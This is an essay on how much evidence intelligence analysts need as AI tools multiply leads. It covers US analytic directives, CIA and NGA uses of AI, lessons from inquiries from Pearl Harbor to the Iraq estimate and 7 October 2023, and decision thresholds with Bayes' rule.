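# Standards of Evidence in Intelligence Analysis When AI Multiplies the Leads

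## Analytic standards and the growth in machine-generated leads

Intelligence analysis turns information about foreign governments, armed groups and individuals into conclusions that officials can use. In *AI and Expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin describes it as a kind of delegation. A policymaker cannot sit in on another country's deliberations or watch its missile sites in person, so an intelligence service observes and interprets them on the policymaker's behalf.

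A standard of evidence is the rule for how much support, and what kind, intelligence analysts need for a step such as opening an inquiry, asserting a conclusion or supporting an action. Courts have named standards, such as proof beyond reasonable doubt, but analysts have nothing so definite. For a long time, the shortage of information helped limit how many leads they had to assess. The Cipher Brief's opinion essay *Intelligence at the Speed of Relevance* traces the usual sequence of the work (collection, processing, analysis, dissemination) to a period when collection was difficult and processing slow. AI systems now search, translate, summarise and flag material faster than people can check it, which makes it harder to leave the standard unstated.

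### From a satellite image to a briefing

In a hypothetical case, a commercial satellite photographs an airfield in a country that the United States watches closely. The image, with its time and coordinates, is raw information that nobody has interpreted yet. Software compares it with last week's image, draws a box around three long vehicles that were not there before, and labels the box "missile launcher".

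That box is a lead, meaning that it points to something that may deserve checking but does not by itself support a conclusion. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, describes its own detection software in much the same way. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists "directing analysts to abnormal or significant activity" among the achievements of Maven, the agency's main programme for finding objects in images.

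Evidence is information that makes one hypothesis more or less probable than its rivals. For example, vehicles in an image of an airfield could be missile launchers, fuel trucks or decoys. Their length is weak evidence for launchers if fuel trucks are just as long. An intercepted order sending a missile unit to that airfield is stronger evidence, because such an order would be surprising if the vehicles were fuel trucks. The order does less to rule out decoys, since a government that plants fake launchers may also plant a fake order.

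The analyst judges that a missile unit has probably moved to the airfield, based on the image, the intercept and perhaps an assumption about how such units travel. A judgment is a conclusion that rests on information, analysis and assumptions. Colleagues and managers review the draft, and a paragraph of it reaches an official in a morning briefing. The official decides what to do, because US intelligence agencies do not recommend policy.

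Software increases the throughput of this process, the number of leads or draft findings a system produces in a given time. An analyst comparing photographs by eye can cover a few airfields in a day. A program can compare every airfield in a region each time a satellite passes over, and each comparison may give someone another lead to check.

### What ICD 203 requires

The main US rules for the later part of that chain stem from the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which Congress passed after the agencies failed to stop the September 11 attacks and wrongly concluded that Iraq held banned weapons. The act required the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, to make someone responsible for the quality of finished intelligence. ODNI issued Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) in 2007 and replaced it with the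 version now in force, *Analytic Standards* (2015).

The directive has changed little since. The director reapproved the standards in June 2023, and there have been two technical amendments. The first made the ombuds, who hears analysts' complaints about bias and politicisation, an independent post. The second required agencies to train analysts in the standards every year.

Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and informed by all available sources, and it must meet nine "tradecraft" standards. Analysts have to:

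1. describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods;
2. express and explain their uncertainty;
3. keep information apart from assumptions and judgments;
4. assess alternative hypotheses;
5. address what the customer needs and what the findings imply;
6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain whether a judgment has changed from earlier analysis;
8. make accurate judgments;
9. use visual material where it helps.

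Under these standards, analysts should state any assumption their argument depends on and explain how their judgment would change if that assumption were wrong. According to ODNI, alternative hypotheses matter most when uncertainty is large or when an unlikely event would have severe results.

For the first standard, analysts follow ICD 206, a companion directive on sourcing. They describe whatever bears on a source's credibility, including its access to the information, its motives and possible bias, the age of the material, and the chance of deliberate deception. ODNI also encourages analysts to write a summary statement on the strengths and weaknesses of the whole source base and to note which sources matter most to the key judgments. Both tasks depend on provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from and what was done to it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence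 Community Directives* dates ICD 206 to January 2015 and lists a December 2024 supplement on citing public, commercial and open-source material.

ICD 203 defines seven expressions of likelihood. Each has an approved synonym, and a product that mixes the two sets of terms must include a note explaining that the paired terms mean the same thing.

| Term | Synonym | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
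| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Some of the bands are wide. If analysts use "likely" exactly as the scale defines it, between a fifth and nearly half of the events they call likely will not happen. An official who hears that missile launchers have "probably" arrived at the airfield should expect such judgments to be wrong about that often.

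Likelihood refers to how probable an event is, while confidence refers to the basis for the judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources and the analyst's grasp of the subject. Anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. An analyst might also give even odds on a coup in a country with no reliable sources, but should have low confidence in that judgment. ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse the two. The rule prohibits "We have high confidence that an attack is likely" but allows "An attack is likely. We have low confidence in this judgment because it depends on a single source."

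The directive does not set an amount of evidence that counts as enough. It has no minimum number of sources and no probability below which an analyst should stay silent. It comes closest in requiring that judgments be "effectively supported by relevant intelligence information and coherent reasoning", but analysts and reviewers must decide what "effectively" means. If anything, the directive discourages silence, because under the eighth standard analysts should not avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. A product can therefore rest on one thin report and still comply, as long as its author describes the report honestly and expresses the uncertainty.

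There is a decent case for this. Agencies often have to warn about things they can barely see, and a fixed quota of sources would silence them when a warning mattered most. ODNI accordingly allows for the purpose of a product, the material behind it, the time available and the customer. But the rules are mostly rules of disclosure, and they apply to analytic products. They give no guidance on which of a thousand boxes on a thousand images an analyst should open first, or on how sure an official should be before acting. (Whether the standards make judgments more accurate is a separate and partly empirical matter.)

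Agencies do enforce analytic standards, at least in retrospect. In February 2026, according to CIA (2026), Director John Ratcliffe ordered the retraction or substantive revision of 19 of the agency's products for failing tradecraft standards and lacking independence from political considerations. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had identified them in a review of hundreds of reports from the previous decade. Such reviews take people and time, and as output grows, agencies have less of both for each product.

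### AI inside the CIA

In an April 2026 speech, CIA Deputy Director Michael Ellis described AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analytic platforms that will help draft key judgments, edit text, compare drafts with tradecraft standards, and sort incoming material and flag trends for people to review (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," Ellis said. Within a decade, though, the CIA expects its officers to manage teams of AI agents, and Ellis called the future systems an "autonomous mission partner". The agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025.

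Ellis also disclosed that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) went further, describing a report written with no human involvement, and reported that AI co-workers would reach all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. Neither outlet reported the subject of the document, who read it, or whether anyone checked it before it went out. Those details matter more for standards of evidence than the authorship does, because "an intelligence report" could be a routine summary of foreign newspapers or a judgment about an adversary's intentions.

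CIA Director Ratcliffe said in June 2026 that the agency would take "smart risks", experiment and correct course rather than wait for a risk-free technology (*Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*). He added that good intelligence still requires good judgment and that only people can decide which path to follow.

Other uses have been running for longer. An opinion essay on AI and tradecraft in The Cipher Brief describes two of them. The CIA's OSIRIS platform uses language models to summarise open-source material and answers analysts' questions through a chatbot. A National Security Agency program identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages so that analysts can find the relevant intercepts among millions. The essay also reports that some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement.

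### More data, more flags and more finished-looking analysis

The growth in leads consists of at least three different increases that put pressure on different parts of the chain from image to briefing, though officials tend to describe them as one flood.

Raw data is growing because there are more sensors. Bredenkamp (2026), NGA's director, told a House subcommittee in April that the volume the agency takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032, or grow by roughly 20 per cent a year or more if the count starts from 2026. NGA already stored over 290 petabytes in Amazon's cloud in 2025. However, analysts never have to deal with most raw data. Defense Daily's *10,000 “Operationally Relevant” Commercial EO Images Provided to NGA Per Week* gives an older count, in which companies supplied 50,000 raw commercial images a week and 10,000 of them were of operational use to analysts. An image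 that nobody opens and no program scans produces no claim about the world, though it takes up storage and may contain a warning that is missed.

The number of flags is growing because programs now scan the images, and each flag is a small claim. Whitworth (2025), NGA's previous director, spoke of "the millions of detects we get a day" in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*. Markham (2026), the deputy director, testified the following March that Maven had passed 30,000 active users, up from the 20,000 Whitworth had reported ten months earlier. Markham also testified that automated tools for detecting change, extracting features and recognising patterns do about 30 per cent of basic analytic work. Even two million detections a day would come to more than 130 for each of NGA's roughly 15,000 staff. Presumably nobody intends to inspect each one, since a known truck at a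 known base needs no inquiry, but a person or a software rule has to decide which to ignore. Markham credited Maven with cutting the time to detect an object of interest by as much as 80 per cent in some cases, but gave no figure for the share of detections that prove correct.

It is easy to mistake the number of leads for the number of discoveries. Fortune (2024) described a project from well before the generative AI boom, in which a Silicon Valley firm analysed unclassified data on Chinese fentanyl trafficking. The firm found twice as many companies and 400 per cent more people involved in illegal or suspicious activity than human-only analysis had. The result impressed intelligence agencies, and may well have deserved to, but "illegal or suspicious" is a broad category. The analysis produced five times as many leads on people, and only checking them could show how many were traffickers.

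The increase in analysis that looks finished is the newest and the hardest to measure. Whitworth mentioned a nearly eightfold rise over three years in NGA's "key publication rates", in a passage about products with Cabinet-level readers, but he attributed it to world events and demand for the agency's work, so it is poor evidence of AI's effect on output. The CIA's machine-made report and its planned drafting assistants are more direct signs. They matter because a machine-made draft arrives at the point where ICD 203 applies, already in the form the directive requires. It can describe its sources, use "likely" correctly, state confidence in a separate sentence and discuss two alternative hypotheses. When a person had to write all that, the form was some sign that a person had thought the analysis through. Software that drafts the judgments and then compares them with the tradecraft standards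 can produce the same form with little effort, so a reviewer learns less from seeing it.

Writers in the CIA's professional literature disagree about how to respond. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, calls generative AI the first "cognitive technology" the agencies have adopted and argues that analysts must keep evaluating both how intelligence was produced and whether it is accurate. Edmondson, in *Judgment Under Tempo*, worries that platforms that reward speed and legibility make deeper understanding harder to sustain, and that the damage rarely shows up as an immediate error. Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, argues in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that failing to change is the greater danger and warns that the agencies could become obsolete before they notice.

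### What ICD 505 adds

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the directive known as ICD 505, makes intelligence agency staff "responsible and accountable" for analysis and decisions that draw on AI. Staff must be able to review, challenge, reject or replace a system's recommendations. Agencies must tell recipients, for example through a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless operational or security reasons prevent it. Agencies must also audit their systems periodically, test them for unexpected shifts in performance and enter each model in a central registry. They must keep data traceable from a system's inputs to its outputs "to the maximum extent practicable".

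Traceability is probably the most useful of these duties for an analyst assessing a machine-generated lead. A registry entry identifies the model that drew the box on the airfield image, while traceability lets the analyst return to the image and check whether the vehicles look like launchers.

By May 2025, NGA had accredited two imagery models under a pilot scheme. In June, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, it adopted standard disclosures for AI-generated products.

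In its only link to the older rules, ICD 505 requires agencies, where relevant, to design and deploy AI so that staff can adhere to ICD 203 and ICD 206. Those two directives don't address quantity, so ICD 505 doesn't either. It sets no maximum error rate for flags, no minimum share of drafts that a person must check and no limit on throughput. Agencies may also waive some of the minimum risk practices if they report the waiver to the community's chief AI officer, normally within three days.

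People inside the CIA know about the gap. Ellis said the agency's analysts are experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite insights from AI. The Cipher Brief's essay on tradecraft lists the questions still open, including how much confidence should accompany a machine-generated finding. Any answer may have to wait for a wider policy review. ODNI's archived list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still includes ICD 203, ICD 206 and ICD 505, under a notice that the community's policies are being reviewed for compliance with executive direction.

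## Missed warnings and false threats in the major inquiries

Two opposite kinds of failure led to ICD 203. The September 11 attacks were a miss, a real threat that analysts failed to warn about. The judgment on Iraq's weapons was a false alarm, a warning about a threat that wasn't there. In the airfield case, dismissing real launchers as fuel trucks would be a miss, and reporting fuel trucks as launchers would be a false alarm.

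An analyst who reports launchers on weaker evidence will miss fewer of them but raise more false alarms, and a stricter analyst will do the opposite. Only better evidence, or better use of it, reduces both errors. Inquiries seldom have to face this trade-off, because governments usually appoint them to explain a single failure. Investigators find the report that somebody set aside before a miss, or the doubts that somebody set aside before a false alarm, and ask why the agencies demanded so much evidence, or so little, before acting.

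Inquiries are also the best public record of what information analysts had when they made mistakes, so they are useful for judging what AI might change. Software that produces more leads should help if agencies fail because they have too few. But if agencies already have the information they need and weigh it badly, don't share it or don't believe it, more leads may not help, or may make the useful ones harder to find.

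### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

When Japanese aircraft attacked the US fleet in Hawaii on 7 December 1941, American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for more than a year. In September, Tokyo had asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships lay in each. After the attack, that looked like a request for a bombing grid. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) explains why it hadn't looked that way earlier. Japanese consulates were reporting on ships in many other ports, so the officers who read the message could reasonably take it for another routine request. Much of the other intelligence pointed to Southeast Asia, which Japan also attacked.

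Wohlstetter called the messages that bore on the Pearl Harbor attack "signals" and the irrelevant or misleading material around them "noise". She argued that the Americans had enough signals but failed to pick them out.

David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, disagreed in *The Intelligence Failure of Pearl Harbor* (1991). He pointed out that none of the intercepts mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor. Japan's leaders had not told their diplomats about it, and the Americans could read very little of the naval code used for the fleet's messages.

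The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the value of more leads in 1941 depended on their source. Another thousand diplomatic messages would probably have added noise, but a few readable naval messages might have revealed that Pearl Harbor was the target. Six months later, codebreakers who had made progress on the naval code identified Midway as Japan's next objective, and US carriers were waiting there.

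Blum and Paté-Cornell's *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* revisits Pearl Harbor as a choice between alerting a decision maker now and waiting to learn more. Waiting may bring better evidence, but it leaves the recipient less time to prepare.

### Believing the evidence in 1973 and 2023

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. The state inquiry that followed, the Agranat Commission (1974), found that the research branch of military intelligence had received numerous warning reports in the days before the attack but had explained them away because of a theory Israelis called "the conception". According to this theory, Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike Israel's airfields, and Syria would not attack without Egypt.

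The forces massed along the two fronts were larger than ever before. Analysts decided that the Syrians had deployed for defence and that the Egyptians were holding an exercise, as they had in the past. On the day before the war, the branch still rated an attack as "low probability", or even "lower than low". At about 4.30 the next morning, after new intelligence arrived, its director warned that war would begin at 18.00, but it began at about 14.00.

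From across a canal, an army preparing an exercise can look much like one preparing an invasion, so another report of Egyptian tanks would have fitted the conception as easily as the earlier ones had. A different kind of information might have shown the conception to be wrong. The director was so sure of the answer that he did not use further means at his disposal that might have produced such information, and the commission criticised him for this.

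The commission also expected the chief of staff to act on less evidence than he would need to predict war. It concluded that, on the data he had, he should have recommended a partial call-up of reserves at the start of that week, and an extensive one by Friday morning even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. Israel's defence plans instead relied on a promise from military intelligence that it would always give enough warning, but the commission found no grounds for that promise.

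Some writers think the commission was unfair to the analysts. *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War*, an essay in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, argues that governments have to proceed on some assumptions, and that flexible working assumptions are normal rather than dogmatic. That is true in general, but the commission objected that this assumption had become outdated and that the research branch's assessments never departed from it.

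Half a century later, on 7 October 2023, Hamas-led gunmen from Gaza killed nearly 1,200 people in Israel and took 251 hostages. This time the Israelis had the attacker's plan. An inquiry by Shin Bet, the domestic security agency, found that Israel had learned of the plan as early as 2018 and that the agency had not considered it a realistic threat (Michigan Public, 2025). Military intelligence obtained a more detailed version, which it called "Jericho Wall", in May 2022, according to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*. Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, has said he learned of the plan only after the war began.

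The Israeli military blamed its failures before the Oct. 7 attack on a decades-long "fundamental misunderstanding" of Hamas, in an English summary given to NPR for *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025). An expert committee under a retired general, Sami Turgeman, then reviewed 25 of the military's own investigations and interviewed about 80 officials. According to Israel National News, it concluded that the surprise did not come from a lack of intelligence. Units had gathered high-quality information that could have prompted an alert, and soldiers watching the Gaza border had noticed signs of enemy activity well before the attack.

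A plan does not prove intent, because armed groups draw up many plans that they never carry out. Analysts could not have learned from the document alone when Hamas would attack or whether it was able to. But the document did give them a specific hypothesis to compare with the border observers' reports. It is still unclear how far anyone made that comparison, because the Turgeman committee also found that the military had not adequately investigated how it handled the plan or the intelligence reports it received over the years.

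The Center for Israel Education (2025) notes that three of the military's findings repeat those of the Agranat Commission: underestimating the enemy, missing warning signs and being unprepared. Another finding on the center's list, overreliance on technological surveillance, was new. In both wars, Israel's main fault was not believing evidence it already had.

### Sharing and connecting reports in 2001 and 2009

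Before the September 11 attacks, the problem was more often that the right people never saw the evidence. The 9/11 Commission, the independent US inquiry that reported in 2004, documented the best-known example. In early 2000 the CIA knew that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member, held a US visa, and it soon learned that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Neither man was put on a watchlist until late August 2001, and less than three weeks later both were on the aircraft that hit the Pentagon. An FBI agent in Phoenix had also warned that summer about extremists at flight schools, but the FBI agents in Minneapolis who arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a suspicious flight student, in August did not know about the warning.

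Intelligence agencies received many threat reports in the summer of 2001, but most pointed to attacks overseas. More reports like these would have done little to help analysts connect the FBI's Phoenix memo about flight students with its Minneapolis investigation of Zacarias Moussaoui. In response, Congress established the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) by statute in 2004 to bring terrorism intelligence together.

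Five years after that reform, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to blow up Northwest Flight 253 as it descended towards Detroit on Christmas Day 2009. The bomb did not detonate properly and other passengers subdued him. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, in *Terrorist Watchlist* (2012), set out what the government had known:

- He had held a valid US visa since June 2008.
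- On 18 November 2009 his father told US embassy officers in Nigeria that he feared his son had come under the influence of extremists in Yemen.
- On 20 November the State Department sent a cable about him to intelligence and law enforcement officials, without naming the father as the source.
- On 23 November NCTC entered him in its general terrorism database, which by itself did not stop anyone from flying.

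The agencies had other reports that would have made the father's warning look much more serious. The Intelligence Community Review Panel, which the Director of National Intelligence appointed under John McLaughlin, a former deputy director of the CIA, examined them in its *Report to the Director of National Intelligence* (2010). One of the agencies' reports described an associate of Anwar al-Aulaqi, a preacher tied to al-Qaeda in Yemen, but gave no name or biographical details. The father had supplied a name and copies of passports but had not explicitly linked his son to terrorism. The CIA did not circulate a draft report on the father's concerns until after the attack. A State Department officer misspelled the son's name in a database search and so did not find his visa.

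Officials disagreed about what kind of failure this was. ASIS's *9-11 Commission Co-Chairs* (2010) reported that the commission's former chairs, Thomas Kean and Lee Hamilton, testified that analysis had failed, not information sharing. The Director of National Intelligence, Dennis Blair, took much the same view. Senators Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr rejected it in comments attached to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010), arguing that some pre-9/11 errors had recurred.

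The committee's own list of 14 points of failure suggests that the senators were at least partly right. According to the list, the CIA report went out too late, and an FBI analyst could not open relevant files because her computer profile was set up wrongly. But the list also includes failures by analysts at both the CIA and NCTC, who had access to the key reports and did not connect them.

McLaughlin's panel thought that "connect the dots" made the task sound too easy. It borrowed Wohlstetter's terms to describe fragmentary clues submerged in thousands of messages a day. Better tools might still have found them. The panel recommended searches that tolerate misspellings and alerts that match new reports with old ones. It also sketched a system that would assemble a file on each suspect, score it against the watchlisting criteria and pass it to an analyst. This is close to what agencies now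 want from AI. Such a tool helps by ranking and joining reports the agencies already hold, and its value depends on how few irrelevant files it sends to analysts along with the important ones.

### A lower bar for the watchlist

The government also lowered the standard of evidence. Embassy officials had recommended putting Abdulmutallab on the No Fly List, but staff at CIA headquarters and NCTC decided they had too little derogatory information to put him on any watchlist. The Senate committee concluded that these staff had interpreted the standard "too rigidly" and did not think they could give extra weight to evidence such as the meeting with his father. The committee's leaders, Feinstein and Bond, had already complained that the No Fly List was "too limited".

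New guidance followed in July 2010. The main change was that a tip from a single source could now be enough to put a name on the watch list if officials considered it credible, which the old rules had not allowed, according to a Washington Post story quoted in Hot Air's *One tip now enough to put name on terror watch list* (2010).

McLaughlin's panel warned in April 2010 that looser standards would probably produce a surge of false positives. It said nominations had already begun to "skyrocket" and that constant warnings risked creating their own signal-to-noise problem. GAO found that by May, nominations were arriving faster than NCTC could process them. The number of US citizens and permanent residents on the No Fly List more than doubled after the attack. By April 2011, the wider watchlist held about 450,000 names, according to AP (2011).

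It is hard to tell whether the change made anyone safer. GAO reported that border officials kept hundreds more listed foreigners off flights to the United States, but that increase measures how often officials used the list and is weak evidence of how many of those people were dangerous. In 2012 nobody was routinely assessing whether watchlist screening achieved its purpose.

Some later evidence about errors comes from GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), which examined 289 complaints that US citizens and residents made between December 2021 and September 2023. The government removed 88 of the people from the list, about a third of those who were on it. It moved another nine to a less restrictive part of the list and found that 21 had never been on it. About four in ten complaints therefore exposed a mistaken identity or led to a change. People who complain are not a fair sample of everyone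 listed, and some of those removed may have belonged on the list when officials first added them.

### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most formal joint judgment, which stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of March 2003, American search teams found no stockpiles and no active nuclear weapons programme. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report on prewar intelligence concluded that most of the estimate's major judgments were either overstated or unsupported by the underlying reporting. In 2005 a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported that the agencies were "dead wrong" in almost all of their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons.

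The agencies had reasons to suspect Iraq. It had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and had hidden a biological programme from UN inspectors until 1995. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that its nuclear work was more advanced than Western agencies had realised. The false alarm of 2002 was partly a reaction to that underestimate. Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence found that analysts had tended to over-react to the earlier error, so that worst-case estimates tended to become the prevailing wisdom.

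Because Iraq had deceived inspectors before, analysts could treat a lack of evidence as a sign of more deception. If inspectors found a warehouse empty, Iraq might have moved the weapons. But an empty warehouse is at least somewhat more likely if there are no weapons than if there are, so finding one should lower an analyst's confidence that the weapons exist, even if only slightly. Skilful concealment can weaken this evidence against the weapons, but it cannot turn it into evidence for them. Silberman and Robb's commission found that analysts had in effect reversed the burden of proof and wanted evidence that Iraq did *not* have weapons.

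Analysts also stacked judgments on earlier judgments, a practice the Senate committee called "layering". In the chemical weapons case, satellite images showed tanker trucks of a type that Iraq had once used around chemical munitions. Analysts inferred from the trucks that Iraq was moving such munitions, from the movements that it had resumed production, and from the production that its stockpile had grown. If the reading of the trucks and each of the three later inferences had an 80 per cent chance of being right, given the step before, the chance that all four were right would be about 41 per cent. In the vocabulary of ICD 203, each step would be on the border between "likely" and "very likely", but the conclusion would be "unlikely" unless other evidence supported it. Readers cannot see this uncertainty if analysts treat the conclusion of one product as fact in the next.

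Silberman and Robb's commission found that analysts had seen increased activity at suspected Iraqi chemical sites partly because US satellites had begun to photograph the sites more often. The analysts could have read every image correctly and still made this error, because they compared a period of sparse coverage with a period of dense coverage and mistook the difference for a change at the sites. Software that counts detections across millions of images could repeat the mistake on a far larger scale if it does not adjust for how often each site is photographed.

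Good evidence was nevertheless scarce. The commission complained that the agencies had collected very little of value, and the claim about mobile biological laboratories rested largely on one defector, code-named Curveball. Better evidence arrived after UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no stockpiles over the following months. Butler's review expressed surprise that British officials had not re-evaluated their intelligence as those results came in. More collection would have helped only if the people assessing it had been willing to change their minds.

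The reforms after Iraq raised the standard for making claims, and much of ICD 203, including its requirements to describe the credibility of sources and assess alternatives, seems to respond to the Iraq estimate. By the summer of 2010, the US government wanted its analysts to be more sceptical when they wrote estimates and less demanding when they nominated names for a watchlist. The two demands are compatible, because telling a president that a country has weapons has different consequences from giving a traveller a second look. But neither reform started from a stated view of how many missed warnings and false threats the government would accept.

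### What hindsight hides

All these inquiries share a weakness. A warning can turn out in four ways, and governments investigate only two of them.

| | The threat was real | The threat was not real |
|---|---|---|
| **Analysts warned** | Correct warning | False alarm: Iraq in 2002 |
| **Analysts did not warn** | Miss: 1941, 1973, 2001, 2009, 2023 | Correct silence |

To judge whether the agencies should have acted on the visit by Abdulmutallab's father in 2009, an inquiry would need to know how many other relatives approached embassies with similar fears, and how many of the people they named turned out to be dangerous. Inquiries rarely count these cases. The Senate committee acknowledged the difficulty in a note on "20-20 hindsight". Officials had repeatedly told it that the reports on Abdulmutallab were among thousands of others, and that other threats had seemed more pressing.

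The same gap affects judgments about 1973. Egypt had also appeared to be preparing for war that spring, and Israel had raised its readiness at considerable expense, but no attack came. The head of military intelligence had correctly thought war unlikely, which must have made his view more persuasive in October. Investigators who start from the October war will tend to see him as stubborn, although a colleague at the time might have trusted him because of his record.

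Knowing the outcome also distorts how people read the evidence. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave participants an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some how it had ended. He asked them all to estimate how likely each possible outcome had been. Those who had been told an outcome rated it as more likely than the others did, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them.

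### Whether better standards can prevent failure

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts concluded from this record that intelligence failures are inevitable, because the evidence is ambiguous and each remedy has drawbacks. If analysts warn more readily, officials get used to false alarms and stop listening. If an agency appoints a devil's advocate to challenge every judgment, colleagues learn to treat the challenge as a ritual. Betts thought that reform could help a little, but that governments should also plan for being surprised. The Agranat Commission had made a similar point when it criticised the military for having no proper plan to meet an attack without warning.

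Robert Jervis (2010), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, accepted many of the criticisms of the Iraq estimate. He argued that better methods would have made analysts in 2002 much less certain, but that given Iraq's history they would probably still have judged that the country had active weapons programmes. He also objected that inquiries infer a bad process from a bad result without checking whether the same process produced correct judgments elsewhere.

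Reformers reply that some failures are inevitable, but that any particular failure could have been avoided. In *Spying Blind*, Amy Zegart (2007) found that most of the changes to US intelligence recommended by a series of studies in the decade before September 11 had led to no action. McLaughlin's panel also insisted that analysts could have found the connections in Abdulmutallab's case, though it conceded that some terrorists would get through whatever the agencies did.

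Jervis's own account of Iraq also gives reformers some support. If officials had read in 2002 that Iraq *probably* had weapons and that the evidence was thin and old, they might still have gone to war, but they would have had a reason to give the inspectors more time.

Erik Dahl (2013) tried to avoid studying only failures. *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* compares attacks that succeeded with attacks that intelligence had helped to prevent, including Pearl Harbor with Midway. Broad strategic warnings were common in both groups. The intelligence successes differed in having precise information about a particular attack and decision makers who were willing to act on it. This counts against the simplest reading of Wohlstetter, that the signals are always there and analysts need only find them. It also gives little support to collecting more for its own sake, since many vague leads do not add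 up to a precise one.

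## How much evidence is enough when threats are rare

Analysts can use decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, to work out how much evidence they need for a task such as writing an estimate or nominating someone for a watchlist. The answer depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be and how rare real threats are among the cases they examine.

### A threshold from the costs of error

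Suppose an official must decide whether to order a strike on the three vehicles at the airfield. If they are fuel trucks, the strike is a mistake that does some amount of harm, C_false. Mistakenly holding back when they are launchers does a different amount, C_miss.

Let p be the probability that the vehicles are launchers. The expected cost of striking is (1 − p) × C_false, because the strike is a mistake only if they are something else. The expected cost of holding back is p × C_miss. The official should strike when p × C_miss is larger than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to:

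p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The right-hand side is the threshold, and it depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. If destroying fuel trucks is nine times as bad as leaving launchers alone, the threshold is 9/10, or 90 per cent. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50 per cent. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, it falls to 5 per cent.

Medical researchers use the same formula to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. The harm of a miss is the lost benefit, so the two versions agree. The paper also adds a term for how heavily a patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease, so two patients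 with identical test results can reasonably choose differently, as can two officials with the same intelligence.

Few officials could put a number on C_false, and doctors haven't used the model much either, partly because its thresholds often look implausibly far from the ones they apply in practice. But the formula can also be used to work backwards from a threshold to the judgment it implies. An official who would strike at 60 per cent is treating a mistaken strike as only one and a half times as bad as a miss, and colleagues can ask whether the official really believes that.

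### Bayes' rule

To compare a case with the threshold, an analyst needs a value for p. Bayes' rule, which Thomas Bayes formulated in the eighteenth century, shows how new evidence should change it. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 90 per cent equals odds of 9 to 1, and 1 per cent equals odds of 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

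Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction*, since declassified by the CIA, explains the rule to analysts with two boxes of poker chips. In one box, 60 per cent of the chips are red and the rest are blue, and in the other the proportions are reversed. A gambler has one of the boxes but doesn't know which, so the odds start even. A red chip is 1.5 times as likely to come from the mostly red box, so drawing one moves the odds to 3 to 2 in favour of that box. Drawing a blue chip next moves them back to even. After 12 red chips and 8 blue, the odds in favour of the mostly red box are about 5 to 1.

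People tend not to reason this way unaided. In University of Michigan experiments that Zlotnick described, participants read a series of events and rated how strongly each pointed to war. When their own ratings implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war, they typically stuck too closely to their starting point and gave 2 to 1.

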